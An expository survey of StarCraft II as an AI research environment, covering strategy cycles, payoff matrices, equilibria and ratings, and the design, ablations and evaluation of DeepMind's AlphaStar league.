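# StarCraft II as a multiagent testbed: strategy populations, evolutionary analysis and limits as a benchmark

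## StarCraft II as a game and as a research environment

StarCraft II is a science-fiction strategy video game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010. It is the sequel to StarCraft (1998), which researchers usually call Brood War after its expansion, and both games have had professional competition for many years. Two players build bases, raise armies and fight in real time, with most of the map hidden from view. Since 2017 researchers have also used StarCraft II to train and compare artificial agents, because success depends heavily on what the other player does. The best-known agent, DeepMind's AlphaStar, reached Grandmaster, the highest league of human players, in 2019. Other groups have built full-game agents that need less computing power to train, studied small teams of cooperating units, and tested language models as players. Nearly all of this work reports a win rate or a rating,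 which means little unless the reader knows who the opponents were, how the agent saw and controlled the game, and under what conditions the matches took place.

### How a game goes

In the usual competitive format, two players face each other. Each chooses one of three races, which have different units and buildings and require different styles of play. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2013) describes the races of the original game in terms that broadly hold for the sequel. Terran units are versatile, Protoss units are strong but slow and expensive to make, and Zerg units are cheap, weak and quick to produce in large numbers.

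Both players start with a small base and a few workers. The workers collect minerals and vespene gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, fighting units, or research that unlocks or improves units. Some purchases require others first. A Terran player who wants marines, the basic infantry, needs a supply depot, then a barracks, and enough workers mining minerals to fund both. Players call the sequence of early purchases a build order. A worker takes minutes to gather back the minerals spent on it, whereas a marine can fight at once but gathers nothing, and much of the early game depends on how players balance the two.

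Players cannot see each other's spending, and they can see only the parts of the map near their own units. To find out what the opponent is building, a player has to send a unit to look, which is called scouting. Scouting takes attention, and the scout is sometimes killed. What the scout saw also goes out of date, so the player must remember it and guess what has happened since.

The game runs in real time. At its "fast" setting, the simulation advances 22.4 times per second, and both sides give orders at the same time. A match lasts from a few minutes to about an hour and ends when one player has lost every building, so destroying the army is not enough to win. Terran buildings can lift off and fly away, which mattered for the earliest learning agents.

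### Why no opening is safe against everything

Strategies in StarCraft II can be non-transitive, meaning that they beat one another in a circle, as three openings show. An early attack spends the first minerals on soldiers and sends them across the map at once. A fast economy spends them on workers and a second base and delays the army. An early defence spends them on bunkers or other fixed protection at home. The early attack tends to beat the fast economy because it arrives before there is an army to meet it. The early defence tends to beat the early attack because the bunkers kill the soldiers, and the attacker, who built fewer workers, is left with the weaker economy. The fast economy tends to beat the early defence because bunkers can't attack it, and its stronger economy will produce a larger army later.

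The pattern also occurs in real games, though less cleanly, because players scout and change their plans. *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (2018), a study of an agent that switches among 25 scripted build orders in Brood War, reports non-transitive win probabilities between them. A 2011 tournament of Brood War programs produced a cycle among its three best entrants. *StarCraft Bots and Competitions*, by Churchill, Preuss and colleagues, reports that over 30 rounds Skynet beat UAlbertaBot 26 times, UAlbertaBot beat AIUR 29 times, and AIUR beat Skynet 19 times. UAlbertaBot attacked early with Zealots, the basic Protoss infantry, and Skynet had a sound economy and an early defence good enough to hold them off. AIUR picked one of five styles at random before each game, so the cycle does not correspond exactly to the three openings above. AIUR's result against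 Skynet is also the weakest evidence for the cycle, since if the two programs were evenly matched, AIUR would still win 19 or more of 30 games about one time in ten.

Skynet nevertheless won that tournament, with 88.9% of its games against 70.3% for AIUR. The organisers ranked the thirteen programs by their average result against the whole field, so a different field could have changed the order. The choice of opponents mattered even more clearly in 2010, when Overmind won an elimination tournament of roughly 60 games with a Zerg army of fast flying units. Its developers did not enter it again, and Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* gives as one reason that they had found it very vulnerable to early attacks by all three races. No opponent in the 2010 tournament had made an early attack good enough to stop it from winning the title.

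### From Brood War bots to the 2017 release

These tournaments grew out of BWAPI, an unofficial interface that programmers published in 2009 after reverse-engineering Brood War. It lets a program read the state of the game and issue commands. The first competition followed in 2010 at the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment (AIIDE), and two more annual contests began in 2011. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues describe in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* how the AIIDE event grew from games that one organiser started by hand on two laptops to 41,580 automated games among 28 programs in 2017. The final ranking that year depended on how long the contest ran. A program named Iron led for most of it but did not learn between games. Two rivals that kept records and changed their choice of strategy against each opponent overtook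 it around round 85 of 110.

The best bots of the early 2010s ranked between D and D+ on a public ladder where average amateurs ranked between C+ and B, according to a survey by Ontañón and colleagues. Most bots followed a fixed overall strategy and used more flexible code only for fighting. Search methods that had worked for chess did not transfer directly. The survey gives about 10¹⁶⁸⁵ possible states for the positions of 400 units on a map of 128 by 128 squares alone, compared with an estimated 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. This is a crude measure of difficulty, since most of those states differ in ways no player would care about, but it explains why nobody expected to search the game exhaustively.

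In November 2016 DeepMind and Blizzard announced that they would open StarCraft II to researchers, and in August 2017 they released the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE). *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) describes its parts: a version of the game that runs on Linux without graphics, Blizzard's programming interface, and PySC2, DeepMind's open-source Python package for connecting learning agents to that interface. SC2LE also includes seven mini-games, each a small exercise such as gathering minerals or defeating a few enemy units.

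PySC2 gives an agent controls similar to a human player's. The agent receives the screen and the overview map as stacks of grids, each recording one property, such as unit type, health or visibility. It acts through commands that resemble clicks and key presses, such as selecting a rectangle of units or moving the selected units to a point. The release also included a "raw" interface, which lists every visible unit and lets a program command each one directly. Vinyals and colleagues regarded using this interface as cheating in any comparison with people, because it removes the camera and allows far greater precision.

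The number of possible actions also depends on the interface. The release announcement, *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds, 2017), puts it at about 100 million on a screen of 84 by 84 points. Nearly all of these come from drawing a selection box, which takes two corner points and a yes-or-no option and so allows 2 × 7,056² combinations. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives roughly 10²⁶ possible choices per step for AlphaStar. This count is larger because AlphaStar's interface let it name any subset of its units in a single command, and it also chose a target and when to look at the game next. On either count, an agent that acts at random has almost no chance of finding a useful plan, because a game of about ten minutes takes thousands of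 such actions and the consequences of an early one may appear only at the end.

Researchers also had practical reasons to use StarCraft II. Blizzard had built the game for people, so nobody could accuse a laboratory of tuning the difficulty to suit its own method. Blizzard also released anonymised replays, recordings from which a program can reconstruct every action in a match, and the 2017 experiments used 800,000 of them. The game had many human players to test against, and Blizzard already measured their strength. When AlphaStar played online in 2019, about 90,000 people on the European server were active enough to hold a league placement.

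In the first experiments, Vinyals and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network by reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. They tested the agents against the easiest of the game's built-in AI opponents, which follow hand-written rules. None of the agents won a game, but some found sensible ways to collect reward that bore little resemblance to normal play. The most successful agent, rewarded only for the outcome, learned to avoid defeat by lifting its Terran buildings out of reach until the game ended in a tie at the 30-minute limit. Agents rewarded with the game's running score, which rises with resources gathered, mostly left their initial workers mining and built nothing else.

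In the simplest mini-game, moving a marine to a marked spot, the agents matched a professional. In the one that required building marines from scratch, the best agent averaged 6 and the professional averaged 133. Networks trained to imitate human replays built more marines in the full game than the reinforcement learning agents built in that mini-game. AlphaStar's training later began with human replays too.

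### Three meanings of "multiagent"

Papers on StarCraft II call it a multiagent problem, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In a two-player game of StarCraft II, each player's opponent is part of the environment, but it reacts and may have trained specifically to win. A plan that works very well against one opponent can therefore fail badly against another, as Overmind's developers found.

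The word can also refer to the units on one side. A player may command hundreds of them, and a researcher can treat each as an agent that has its own partial view, makes its own decisions and shares a goal with the others, which makes the problem cooperative. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles, takes this approach. AlphaStar instead uses one network to command the whole army, so its victories do not show whether separately controlled units can coordinate.

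Finally, there may be a population of trained agents. AlphaStar's developers ran a league in which several agents trained at once against one another and against frozen copies from earlier in training. The league had almost 900 players by the end. Only two of them play in any match, but the multiagent question is about the whole population, for instance whether it contains a counter to every strategy its members can produce, or whether training is just cycling through the same strategies.

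### Measuring strategies against one another

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to a probability for each possible action. In StarCraft agents it is usually a neural network. Once training stops, the policy is frozen and specifies a complete way of playing, and analysts of populations treat each frozen policy as one strategy. They can then ignore what happens inside a match and record only who won.

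A payoff matrix collects those records. The matrix below uses invented numbers for the three openings from earlier. Each opening wins 70% of its games against one of the others and loses 70% of its games against the third. Each entry is the percentage of games the row strategy wins against the column strategy, with no draws.

| | Early attack | Fast economy | Early defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attack | 50 | 70 | 30 |
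| Fast economy | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Early defence | 70 | 30 | 50 |

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a player who wins 70% of games averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 per game, and the opponent averages −0.4.

When the entries come from matches that agents have played, the matrix defines an empirical game in which each player's only move is to pick a strategy, and the matrix gives the expected result. Tavares (2017), in *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games*, treated the choice among Brood War bots this way, estimated the matrix from average match results, and found cycles. He also built MegaBot, a program that learned from its results which of three existing bots to use. It outperformed each of the three but could not do much better, because none of them could beat the strongest entrants and choosing well among strategies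 does not create a new one. Tavares also points out that guarantees from the simplified game do not hold in the real one, where an opponent can give any order at any moment and so can do things the matrix omits.

A player of the empirical game can use a mixed strategy, which means assigning a probability to each strategy and drawing one at random before every match. Suppose an opponent attacks early half the time and divides the rest equally between economy and defence. Against this mixture, the early attack wins 0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 50% of games. The same calculation gives 45% for the fast economy and 55% for the early defence. Early defence is therefore the best response, the strategy that scores highest against that opponent.

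In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures from which neither player can gain by deviating. Here both players choose each opening one third of the time. Any reply to that mixture wins (50 + 70 + 30) / 3 = 50% of games, so neither player gains by deviating. The exploitability of a strategy or mixture is the amount a best-responding opponent can gain against it. Measured as the opponent's win rate above 50%, exploitability is 20 percentage points for a player who always attacks early, 5 points for the lopsided mixture above, and zero for the equilibrium.

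A strategy that is hard to exploit may still win few games against a weak opponent. Against someone who attacks early in every game, the equilibrium mixture wins only half the time, while early defence wins 70%. Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2016), in *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, compared ways of choosing among bots from the 2015 AIIDE tournament and concluded that it helps to leave the equilibrium when the opponent chooses badly. An equilibrium also depends on which strategies are in the matrix. If a fourth opening is added that beats each of these three in 60% of games, the new equilibrium is to play that opening every time, and the exploitability of the old mixture rises from zero to 10 points. The exploitability reported for a StarCraft population therefore depends heavily on which opponents were used to search for exploits.

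Ratings compress the matrix further, to one number per player. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated d points above another should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 147 points. MMR, Blizzard's match-making rating, also relates rating gaps to win probabilities, but with a different curve. In the version that Vinyals and colleagues used to rate AlphaStar, a 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 298 points, so Elo and MMR gaps cannot be compared directly.

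No set of ratings can represent a cycle. If the early attack is rated 147 Elo points above the fast economy, and the fast economy 147 above the early defence, the formula predicts that the early attack beats the early defence in 84% of games, but in the matrix it wins 30%. If all three play each other equally often, they end up with identical ratings, which wrongly predict an even contest in every pairing. Ratings work much better where results are mostly transitive. Vinyals and colleagues found that actual win rates for human players above 6,000 MMR closely followed the model, at least when averaged over many opponents.

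To compare whole populations, the same researchers used relative population performance, the expected result between two populations when each plays its equilibrium mixture against the other. For example, if population A contains all three openings and population B contains only early attack and fast economy, A wins exactly 50% of games averaged over every pairing, so B appears no worse off without early defence. At equilibrium, A plays early attack two thirds of the time and early defence one third, while B plays early attack two thirds of the time and fast economy one third. A then wins 56.7% of games, and neither side can do better by changing its mixture. Adding a second copy of fast economy to A would lower the plain average to 47.5% but would not change the relative population performance, since A has no reason to play it. The measure still depends on the opposing population. If B had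 only early attack, A would always play early defence and win 70% of games.

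## How AlphaStar's league produced its strategies

DeepMind first trained neural networks to imitate recorded human games, and every player in AlphaStar's league descended from one of these networks. DeepMind then improved the players by reinforcement learning, with a matchmaking system choosing their opponents from the league. Vinyals and colleagues described the procedure and tested many of its parts separately, so readers can see where the league's strategies came from and which ones it was unlikely to find.

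### Imitating human players

The imitation data came from 971,000 replays of games by players rated above 3,500 MMR, roughly the top 22%. DeepMind trained one network for each race. At each step the network receives the overview map, a list of units and general facts such as the player's resources, and it keeps a memory of earlier steps. It then chooses, in order, what to do, when to look at the game again, which units should act, and where. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the target can suit the type of action.

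The network assigns a probability to every available option, and training raises the probability of the option the human took. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. For a single recorded choice, the divergence reduces to −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to that choice. It is 1.39 when p = 0.25 and 0.69 when p = 0.5.

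At this stage, changes to the basic network's design raised its win rate against "elite", one of the stronger built-in AIs, from zero to 87%. Letting the network choose its own delay between actions brought the rate to 7%, and adding a component for picking units out of a list brought it to 36%. A transformer, which relates each unit to all the others, raised it to 71%, and placing the information about each unit at its position on the map raised it to 87%. DeepMind then trained the networks further on 16,000 winning games by players above 6,200 MMR, and the win rate in Protoss against Protoss games rose from 87% to 96%. These networks could build every unit in the game, varied their play from one game to the next, and already ranked above 84% of human players.

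DeepMind also needed a way to specify a style of play. It extracted a summary called z from each replay. The first part of z is the build order, defined as the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed. The second part records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at any time during the game. The network received z as an extra input while it learned to imitate the replay, so it learned to associate each summary with the corresponding play. DeepMind set z to zero in 10% of cases, which taught the same network to play without a specified style. It also set z to zero when AlphaStar later played people online.

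### Learning from wins and losses

Each agent began reinforcement learning as a copy of the imitation network. It received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and a late win counted as much as an early one. Since a game involves thousands of actions but only one result, the agent also trained a value function, which estimated from the current situation how the game would end. Training made actions more probable if they led to a better result than the estimate, and less probable if they led to a worse one.

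During training, the value function receives both players' observations, while the policy receives only its own side's. This helps because a loss may be due to something the opponent did out of sight, and a value function without that information will attribute the loss to the agent's latest actions. Vinyals and colleagues tested this by training agents against a fixed set of ten opponents. Agents won 82% of games when the value function received the opponent's observations and 22% when it did not.

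Training was also harder because the games always came from a slightly older copy of the policy. Many machines played at once and fetched new parameters every ten seconds, and the learning system used each batch of data twice. A standard correction, V-trace, gives less weight to actions that the current policy would be less likely to take. With V-trace alone, agents won 49% of games against the fixed opponents. Updating the value function without that correction raised the win rate to 73%, and a new method called the upgoing policy update (UPGO) raised it to 82%.

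UPGO changes the result that the agent credits to an action. If r is the reward at a step, V is the value function's estimate and Q is the estimated value of a particular action, the credited result G is

G(t) = r(t) + G(t+1) if Q(t+1) ≥ V(t+1), and otherwise G(t) = r(t) + V(t+1).

The calculation uses what actually happened as long as the following actions are at least as good as expected, and switches to the estimate at the first action that is worse. A good opening therefore keeps its credit even if the agent loses the game through mistakes ten minutes later.

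None of this solves the problem of finding new strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so ordinary trial and error pushes it back to ground units.

DeepMind addressed this by continuing to use human data during reinforcement learning. In some games a main agent, the kind meant to become strong in general, received a z drawn at random from the human replays and earned extra reward for following it. The reward for the build order depended on the edit distance between the agent's sequence and the one in z, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The reward for the list of things present in the game depended on the number of entries that differed. Each kind of extra reward was active with a probability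 of 25%. In other games the agent received no z and could choose its own strategy.

All agents also received a penalty, again a KL divergence, when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. Even if human players almost never send their workers into battle, an agent can learn to do so when the extra wins outweigh the penalty.

### Choosing whom to play

The simplest way to find opponents is self-play, in which an agent plays against its current self. DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, names forgetting as the best-known weakness of this method. The three openings described earlier show how it happens. An agent that attacks early meets a copy that does the same, so it learns to defend. Against a copy that defends, it learns to expand its economy, and against a copy that expands, it learns to attack early again. It beats its latest version at every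 step but returns to the strategy it started with.

Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against all earlier versions equally often. If the agent has attacked early for half of its history and defended for the other half, then under the invented 70–30 results used earlier, early defence wins 60% of games against that history, fast economy 50% and early attack 40%. The agent therefore keeps defending, where plain self-play would have switched to the economy. As the history grows, the shares of the three openings approach one third each, which is the Nash equilibrium. This convergence holds in general for two-player zero-sum games, but only for the mixture of all versions, and only if each new version is a best response to the earlier ones or comes ever closer to being one. Training a neural network on StarCraft does not guarantee that it will meet this condition.

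There is also a practical problem. After a few weeks, most earlier versions are so weak that the agent beats them nearly every time and learns nothing from the games. DeepMind reports that fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents in StarCraft II. Its replacement, prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), picks opponents according to how the agent does against them. If w(B) is the agent's probability of beating opponent B, PFSP selects B with probability

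f(w(B)) / Σ f(w(C)),

where the sum runs over all candidates C. The function f decides which opponents get priority. The default is f_hard(w) = (1 − w)^p, which favours opponents that beat the agent, and a larger p makes the preference stronger. The alternative is f_var(w) = w(1 − w), which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength.

If the agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, their weights under f_hard with p = 2 are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64. Dividing each weight by the total, 0.90, gives each opponent's share of the games. Under f_var the weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16.

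| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Fictitious self-play | PFSP with f_hard, p = 2 | PFSP with f_var |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

DI-engine's open-source reimplementation of the matchmaking, *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, uses p = 2 for main agents. It uses the same squared weighting for league exploiters, one of the two kinds of exploiter in the league, whereas another reconstruction, described by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, uses a capped linear weighting for them.

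The default weighting matters most when the league contains a rare but effective counter. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against each of 99 past players but only 10% against the 100th. Fictitious self-play gives that last player 1% of the games, and learning to beat it every time would raise the agent's average win rate by less than one percentage point. With f_hard and p = 2, the last player gets 45% of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe fictitious self-play as maximising the average result and f_hard as approximately maximising the worst one.

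Concentrating on the hardest opponents also has drawbacks. An agent learns little from an opponent that beats it every time, and f_var is meant for such cases. Under f_hard, an agent never plays opponents it always beats, so its training matches would not reveal that it had forgotten how to beat them. DeepMind therefore ran additional matches solely to keep the league's payoff matrix up to date.

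### Main agents and exploiters

PFSP can only choose among existing opponents, so it cannot expose a weakness that no agent in the league can exploit. DeepMind compares its solution to the way people practise: a player may ask a friend to repeat one particular attack to reveal flaws, whether or not that attack would work against anyone else. The league therefore included some agents meant to beat everyone and others meant to find weaknesses. They all used the same kind of network but differed in which opponents they faced, when DeepMind saved a frozen copy, and whether they were then reset to the imitation network.

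| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all past players; 15% PFSP against past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, and past ones when the current ones are too strong | PFSP against all past players |
| Frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps |
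| Return to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | With 25% probability after every copy |

In self-play, main agents play the latest main agents of all three races. If there are no forgotten players or strong exploiters to revisit, the remaining 15% of games are also self-play.

A main exploiter starts as a fairly ordinary imitator of human play, and the current main agents usually beat it easily. If it wins fewer than 20% of games, it also plays older versions of the main agents, chosen with f_var, so that it can improve gradually. Once a copy of it joins the league, PFSP matches the main agents against that copy, and does so often if the copy beats them. The exploiter itself starts again from human play and may find a different weakness. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Their own strategies can have major weaknesses because no main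 exploiter trains against them.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculate in *TStarBot-X* that each main agent contributed about 86 players to the league, one every 12 hours or so. If the exploiters usually ran to their step limits, each league exploiter also contributed about 86 and each main exploiter about 43. The league would then have contained 258 main players, 129 main exploiters and 516 league exploiters, a total of 903, which fits the reported figure of almost 900. More than two thirds of these players would have been exploiters.

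An earlier DeepMind post, also titled *AlphaStar* (January 2019), describes a league trained for 14 days on Protoss games only. New competitors branched off from existing ones, and each had its own learning objective, such as beating one specific rival or winning while building more of a certain unit. These objectives changed during training. Early agents often used risky surprise attacks, such as building Photon Cannons, a defensive structure, next to the enemy base, while later agents built stronger economies. The October version replaced the individual objectives with the three fixed roles and ran without human intervention, starting only from imitation networks.

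### The computing bill

Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 third-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for machine learning. Half of the TPUs computed the agent's actions in 16,000 simultaneous matches, and the other half updated its network. The whole league used 384 TPUs and ran 192,000 matches at a time. Han and colleagues put the number of CPU cores running the game at 50,400.

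The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) puts the cost of the TPUs at $3,244,032, based on Google's public price of $8 per device per hour. DeepMind presumably paid less because it shares a parent company with Google, but the figure excludes the ordinary processors, the tests of individual components and any failed attempts.

Estimates of the number of arithmetic operations differ by a factor of about three. In comments on the blog post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), alexlyzhov estimated 2 × 10²³ operations, assuming that the hardware ran at a third of its maximum speed. Another commenter lowered this to 6 × 10²², arguing that alexlyzhov had confused TPU chips with the boards that hold them. The higher figure looks better supported, because Vinyals and colleagues describe eight-core devices, and a third-generation TPU board has eight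 cores while a single chip has two.

Exploiters accounted for much of the computation, since nine of the twelve agents were exploiters that DeepMind never intended to use against people. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the added computation as a drawback of having three agent types.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the system's parts by removing or changing them one at a time. Repeating the full 44-day run for each test would have been far too expensive, so they used a smaller setup: one map, Protoss against Protoss, and 10¹⁰ training steps. At the league's speed of about 50,000 steps per second, that takes a little over two days. Except in tests of the league's composition, they trained only main agents, which split their games equally between self-play and PFSP.

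Every agent received an Elo rating from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents. A bot that does nothing was rated zero, the "very easy" built-in AI 418, and the elite one 603. The article gives two formulas for converting rating gaps into win rates and treats them as roughly equal, but for a gap of 284 points one gives 67% and the other 76%. The standard chess formula would give 84%, so rating gaps on this scale are not equivalent to those in chess.

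Human data had the largest effect of anything DeepMind tested. An agent trained without it scored 149, well below the very easy AI, while the imitation network scored 936 before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning that only started from this network raised the score to just 1,020. Adding the penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding z raised it to 1,540. The agent therefore improved much more in two days of reinforcement learning when training kept pulling it back towards human play. The tests don't show whether an agent without human data would have caught up given months, though DeepMind thought there was almost no chance of it.

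The researchers compared matchmaking methods on strength and, separately, on forgetting. They measured forgetting by taking the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging it over training.

| Opponents during training | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
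| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone was nearly as strong as the combination, since a gap of 21 points changes the win rate in a direct match by only a percentage point or two. But on average, the self-play agent lost more often than it won against at least one of its own predecessors. Training only against past versions, through prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), prevented most of this forgetting but made learning much slower. Combining the two methods kept learning fast while limiting forgetting. These runs lasted only two days, while the real league trained for 44. Agents in the league had far more past versions they could forget how to beat, so the short runs may understate how much PFSP mattered there.

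Adding exploiters improved the main agents further. Their rating was 1,540 when they trained by themselves, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with league exploiters as well. The relative population performance of the whole league rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. Two features of the comparison probably overstate the size of the gain. If the limit of 10¹⁰ steps applied to each agent separately, the leagues with exploiters received more training in total. The test opponents also included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, alongside 20 early main agents and 17 agents trained to follow hand-picked human strategies, and a main agent that has practised against league exploiters has an advantage against opponents produced in the same way.

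Loosening the limit on AlphaStar's actions unexpectedly made it weaker. The agents could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Doubling the limit lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392, while halving it hardly changed the rating, at 1,536. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions may spend their training refining their control of individual units and learn fewer strategies. If so, a limit introduced to make games against people fairer also changed which strategies the league discovered.

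### Which strategies the league could find

Liu and colleagues, who rebuilt AlphaStar on a small scale, object that its heavy use of human data makes agents more likely to copy people than to explore new strategies. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player who advised DeepMind, called AlphaStar's strategies and style entirely its own. Both can be right, because the penalty compares the probabilities of single actions, and small departures can add up over thousands of actions to a game that looks strange to a professional. However, surprising a professional does not necessarily mean that an agent has searched far from human play, and the test without human data produced no competent agent for comparison.

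Human knowledge also entered through the choice of what z records, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that designing it required knowledge of StarCraft. Because z records openings and the kinds of units in a game, it preserves variety in those respects. It omits other aspects of play, such as where a player attacks or how a player responds to what a scout has seen.

The exploiters had even less chance than the main agents to move away from human play. A main exploiter returned to the imitation network after at most 4 × 10⁹ steps, or about a day of training. A league exploiter had a one-in-four chance of returning after each copy, so it typically trained for about two days before a reset. The resets kept the exploiters varied but made them unlikely to discover a counter that takes a week to learn.

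Later work suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters missed some weaknesses. Han and colleagues first copied the AlphaStar design on a smaller budget, for games between Zerg players, and found that the variety of strategies in their league became very limited within five days. They restored variety by starting some exploiters from networks trained on particular human strategies. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, which had no such goals.

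The league is a poor guide to how common or how good a strategy is in StarCraft II as a whole. Its strategies developed from human play and were rewarded for beating the opponents they were matched with at the time. Some are included only because an exploiter reached its step limit and the system saved a copy, whether or not the exploiter had found a weakness. If no player in the league beats a certain main agent, this shows only that the exploiters found no counter within a day or two of starting from human play, not that no counter exists.

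## What the games between league players show

To help judge the league's progress, Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind ran a round-robin tournament, outside training, among all the players saved over the 44 days. The results form a payoff matrix with almost 900 rows and as many columns, which several groups have since used to study how strategies in StarCraft II relate to one another. The matrix is a good record of what happened in the league, but it is much less certain that it describes StarCraft II more generally, because a single training process produced every player in it.

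### Ratings and equilibrium weights

The main agents' ratings rose steadily for all three races. DeepMind calculated each rating from games against the entire league and set the elite built-in AI at zero. Such ratings depend on which other agents are in the pool, and the league contained many near-copies because DeepMind saved a frozen copy of each main agent about twice a day. In the invented example, the three openings earn equal ratings. If a second copy of fast economy joins the pool, early attack's average result rises from 50% to 56.7% and early defence's falls to 43.3%, although none of the openings has changed. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that Elo's prediction errors can grow very quickly as such clones join.

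Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo can also misrank players when there are no clones or cycles. Suppose player A beats both B and C in 55% of games, and B beats C in 95%. A beats everyone but averages 55%, while B averages 70% and gets the higher rating. A rising rating in the league could therefore come partly from beating weak players more often.

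The Nash equilibrium is less sensitive to copies because they split the original's weight. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the equilibrium over all the players that existed at each point in training, and most of its weight fell on recent ones. Player 40, for example, was created on day 20 and held some of the weight for five days, until newer players completely dominated it.

If the league had been cycling through the same strategies, older players would have kept their weight. With the three openings, the equilibrium would still give each opening a third of the weight, however old the players using it were. The actual weights are good evidence that later players made earlier ones redundant. The later players may still have had weaknesses, because an equilibrium accounts only for strategies in the matrix, and Player 40 also looked indispensable until a better player appeared.

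Meanwhile, the main exploiters' ratings fell. Each exploiter restarted from human play and had only about a day to train, so the decline suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit within that time. But main exploiters train only to beat main agents, while their ratings cover the whole league. An exploiter that could beat only one main agent would also have a low rating. The decline could therefore mean that the main agents had fewer weaknesses, or that exploiting the remaining ones required a more specialized exploiter.

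### Seventeen strategies from outside the league

The second test used opponents that the main agents had never met. DeepMind trained 17 validation agents in a setup with main agents and no exploiters. It gave each validation agent a different hand-picked strategy by fixing z, the summary of a style of play. One attacked with Photon Cannons, and another built flying units early.

The researchers counted the pairings in which one side won more than 80 of 160 games. According to the article's main text, the main agents did better over time. The graph's caption reverses the two sides and describes a growing share of validation agents beating the main agents. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the caption presents the result as proof of the league's robustness.

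This count is coarse because it treats 81 wins in 160 games the same as 160 wins. A player exactly as strong as its opponent would pass the threshold about 47% of the time. The trend therefore shows the direction of change but not how safe the main agents had become.

The validation agents also learned from the same human replays as the league's players, and the main agents had practised openings drawn from those replays. Although DeepMind kept the validation agents out of training, their strategies may have appeared in it. The test is reasonable evidence that the main agents could handle a range of recognisable human openings, but it does not show how they would do against strategies no human plays.

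### Three million cycles

Vinyals and colleagues also used the matrix to count cycles of three players in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of their games. They found around 3,000,000 such cycles with at least one exploiter and around 200 with only main agents.

A league of 900 players contains about 121 million groups of three, so roughly one group in 40 was a cycle. If a coin toss had decided the better player in every pairing, one group in four would have been a cycle. Exploiters also made up most of the league, so they had far more chances to appear in a cycle. The earlier estimate of 258 frozen main agents gives only about 2.8 million groups made up entirely of main agents, and about one in 14,000 of those was a cycle. Cycles were therefore about 360 times as common in groups with an exploiter, which is much smaller than the difference in the raw counts.

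The 70% threshold excludes milder cycles. Two copies of a main agent saved twelve hours apart are likely to be closely matched, and if they are, neither beats the other often enough for their matchup to count as part of a cycle. Even so, Vinyals and colleagues report that recent main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters.

Much of that order comes from the training, because later copies of a main agent had practised against earlier ones. Main exploiters never trained against one another, so when two of them met in the round-robin, the result depended on how their specialities happened to interact. It isn't surprising that so many cycles included them.

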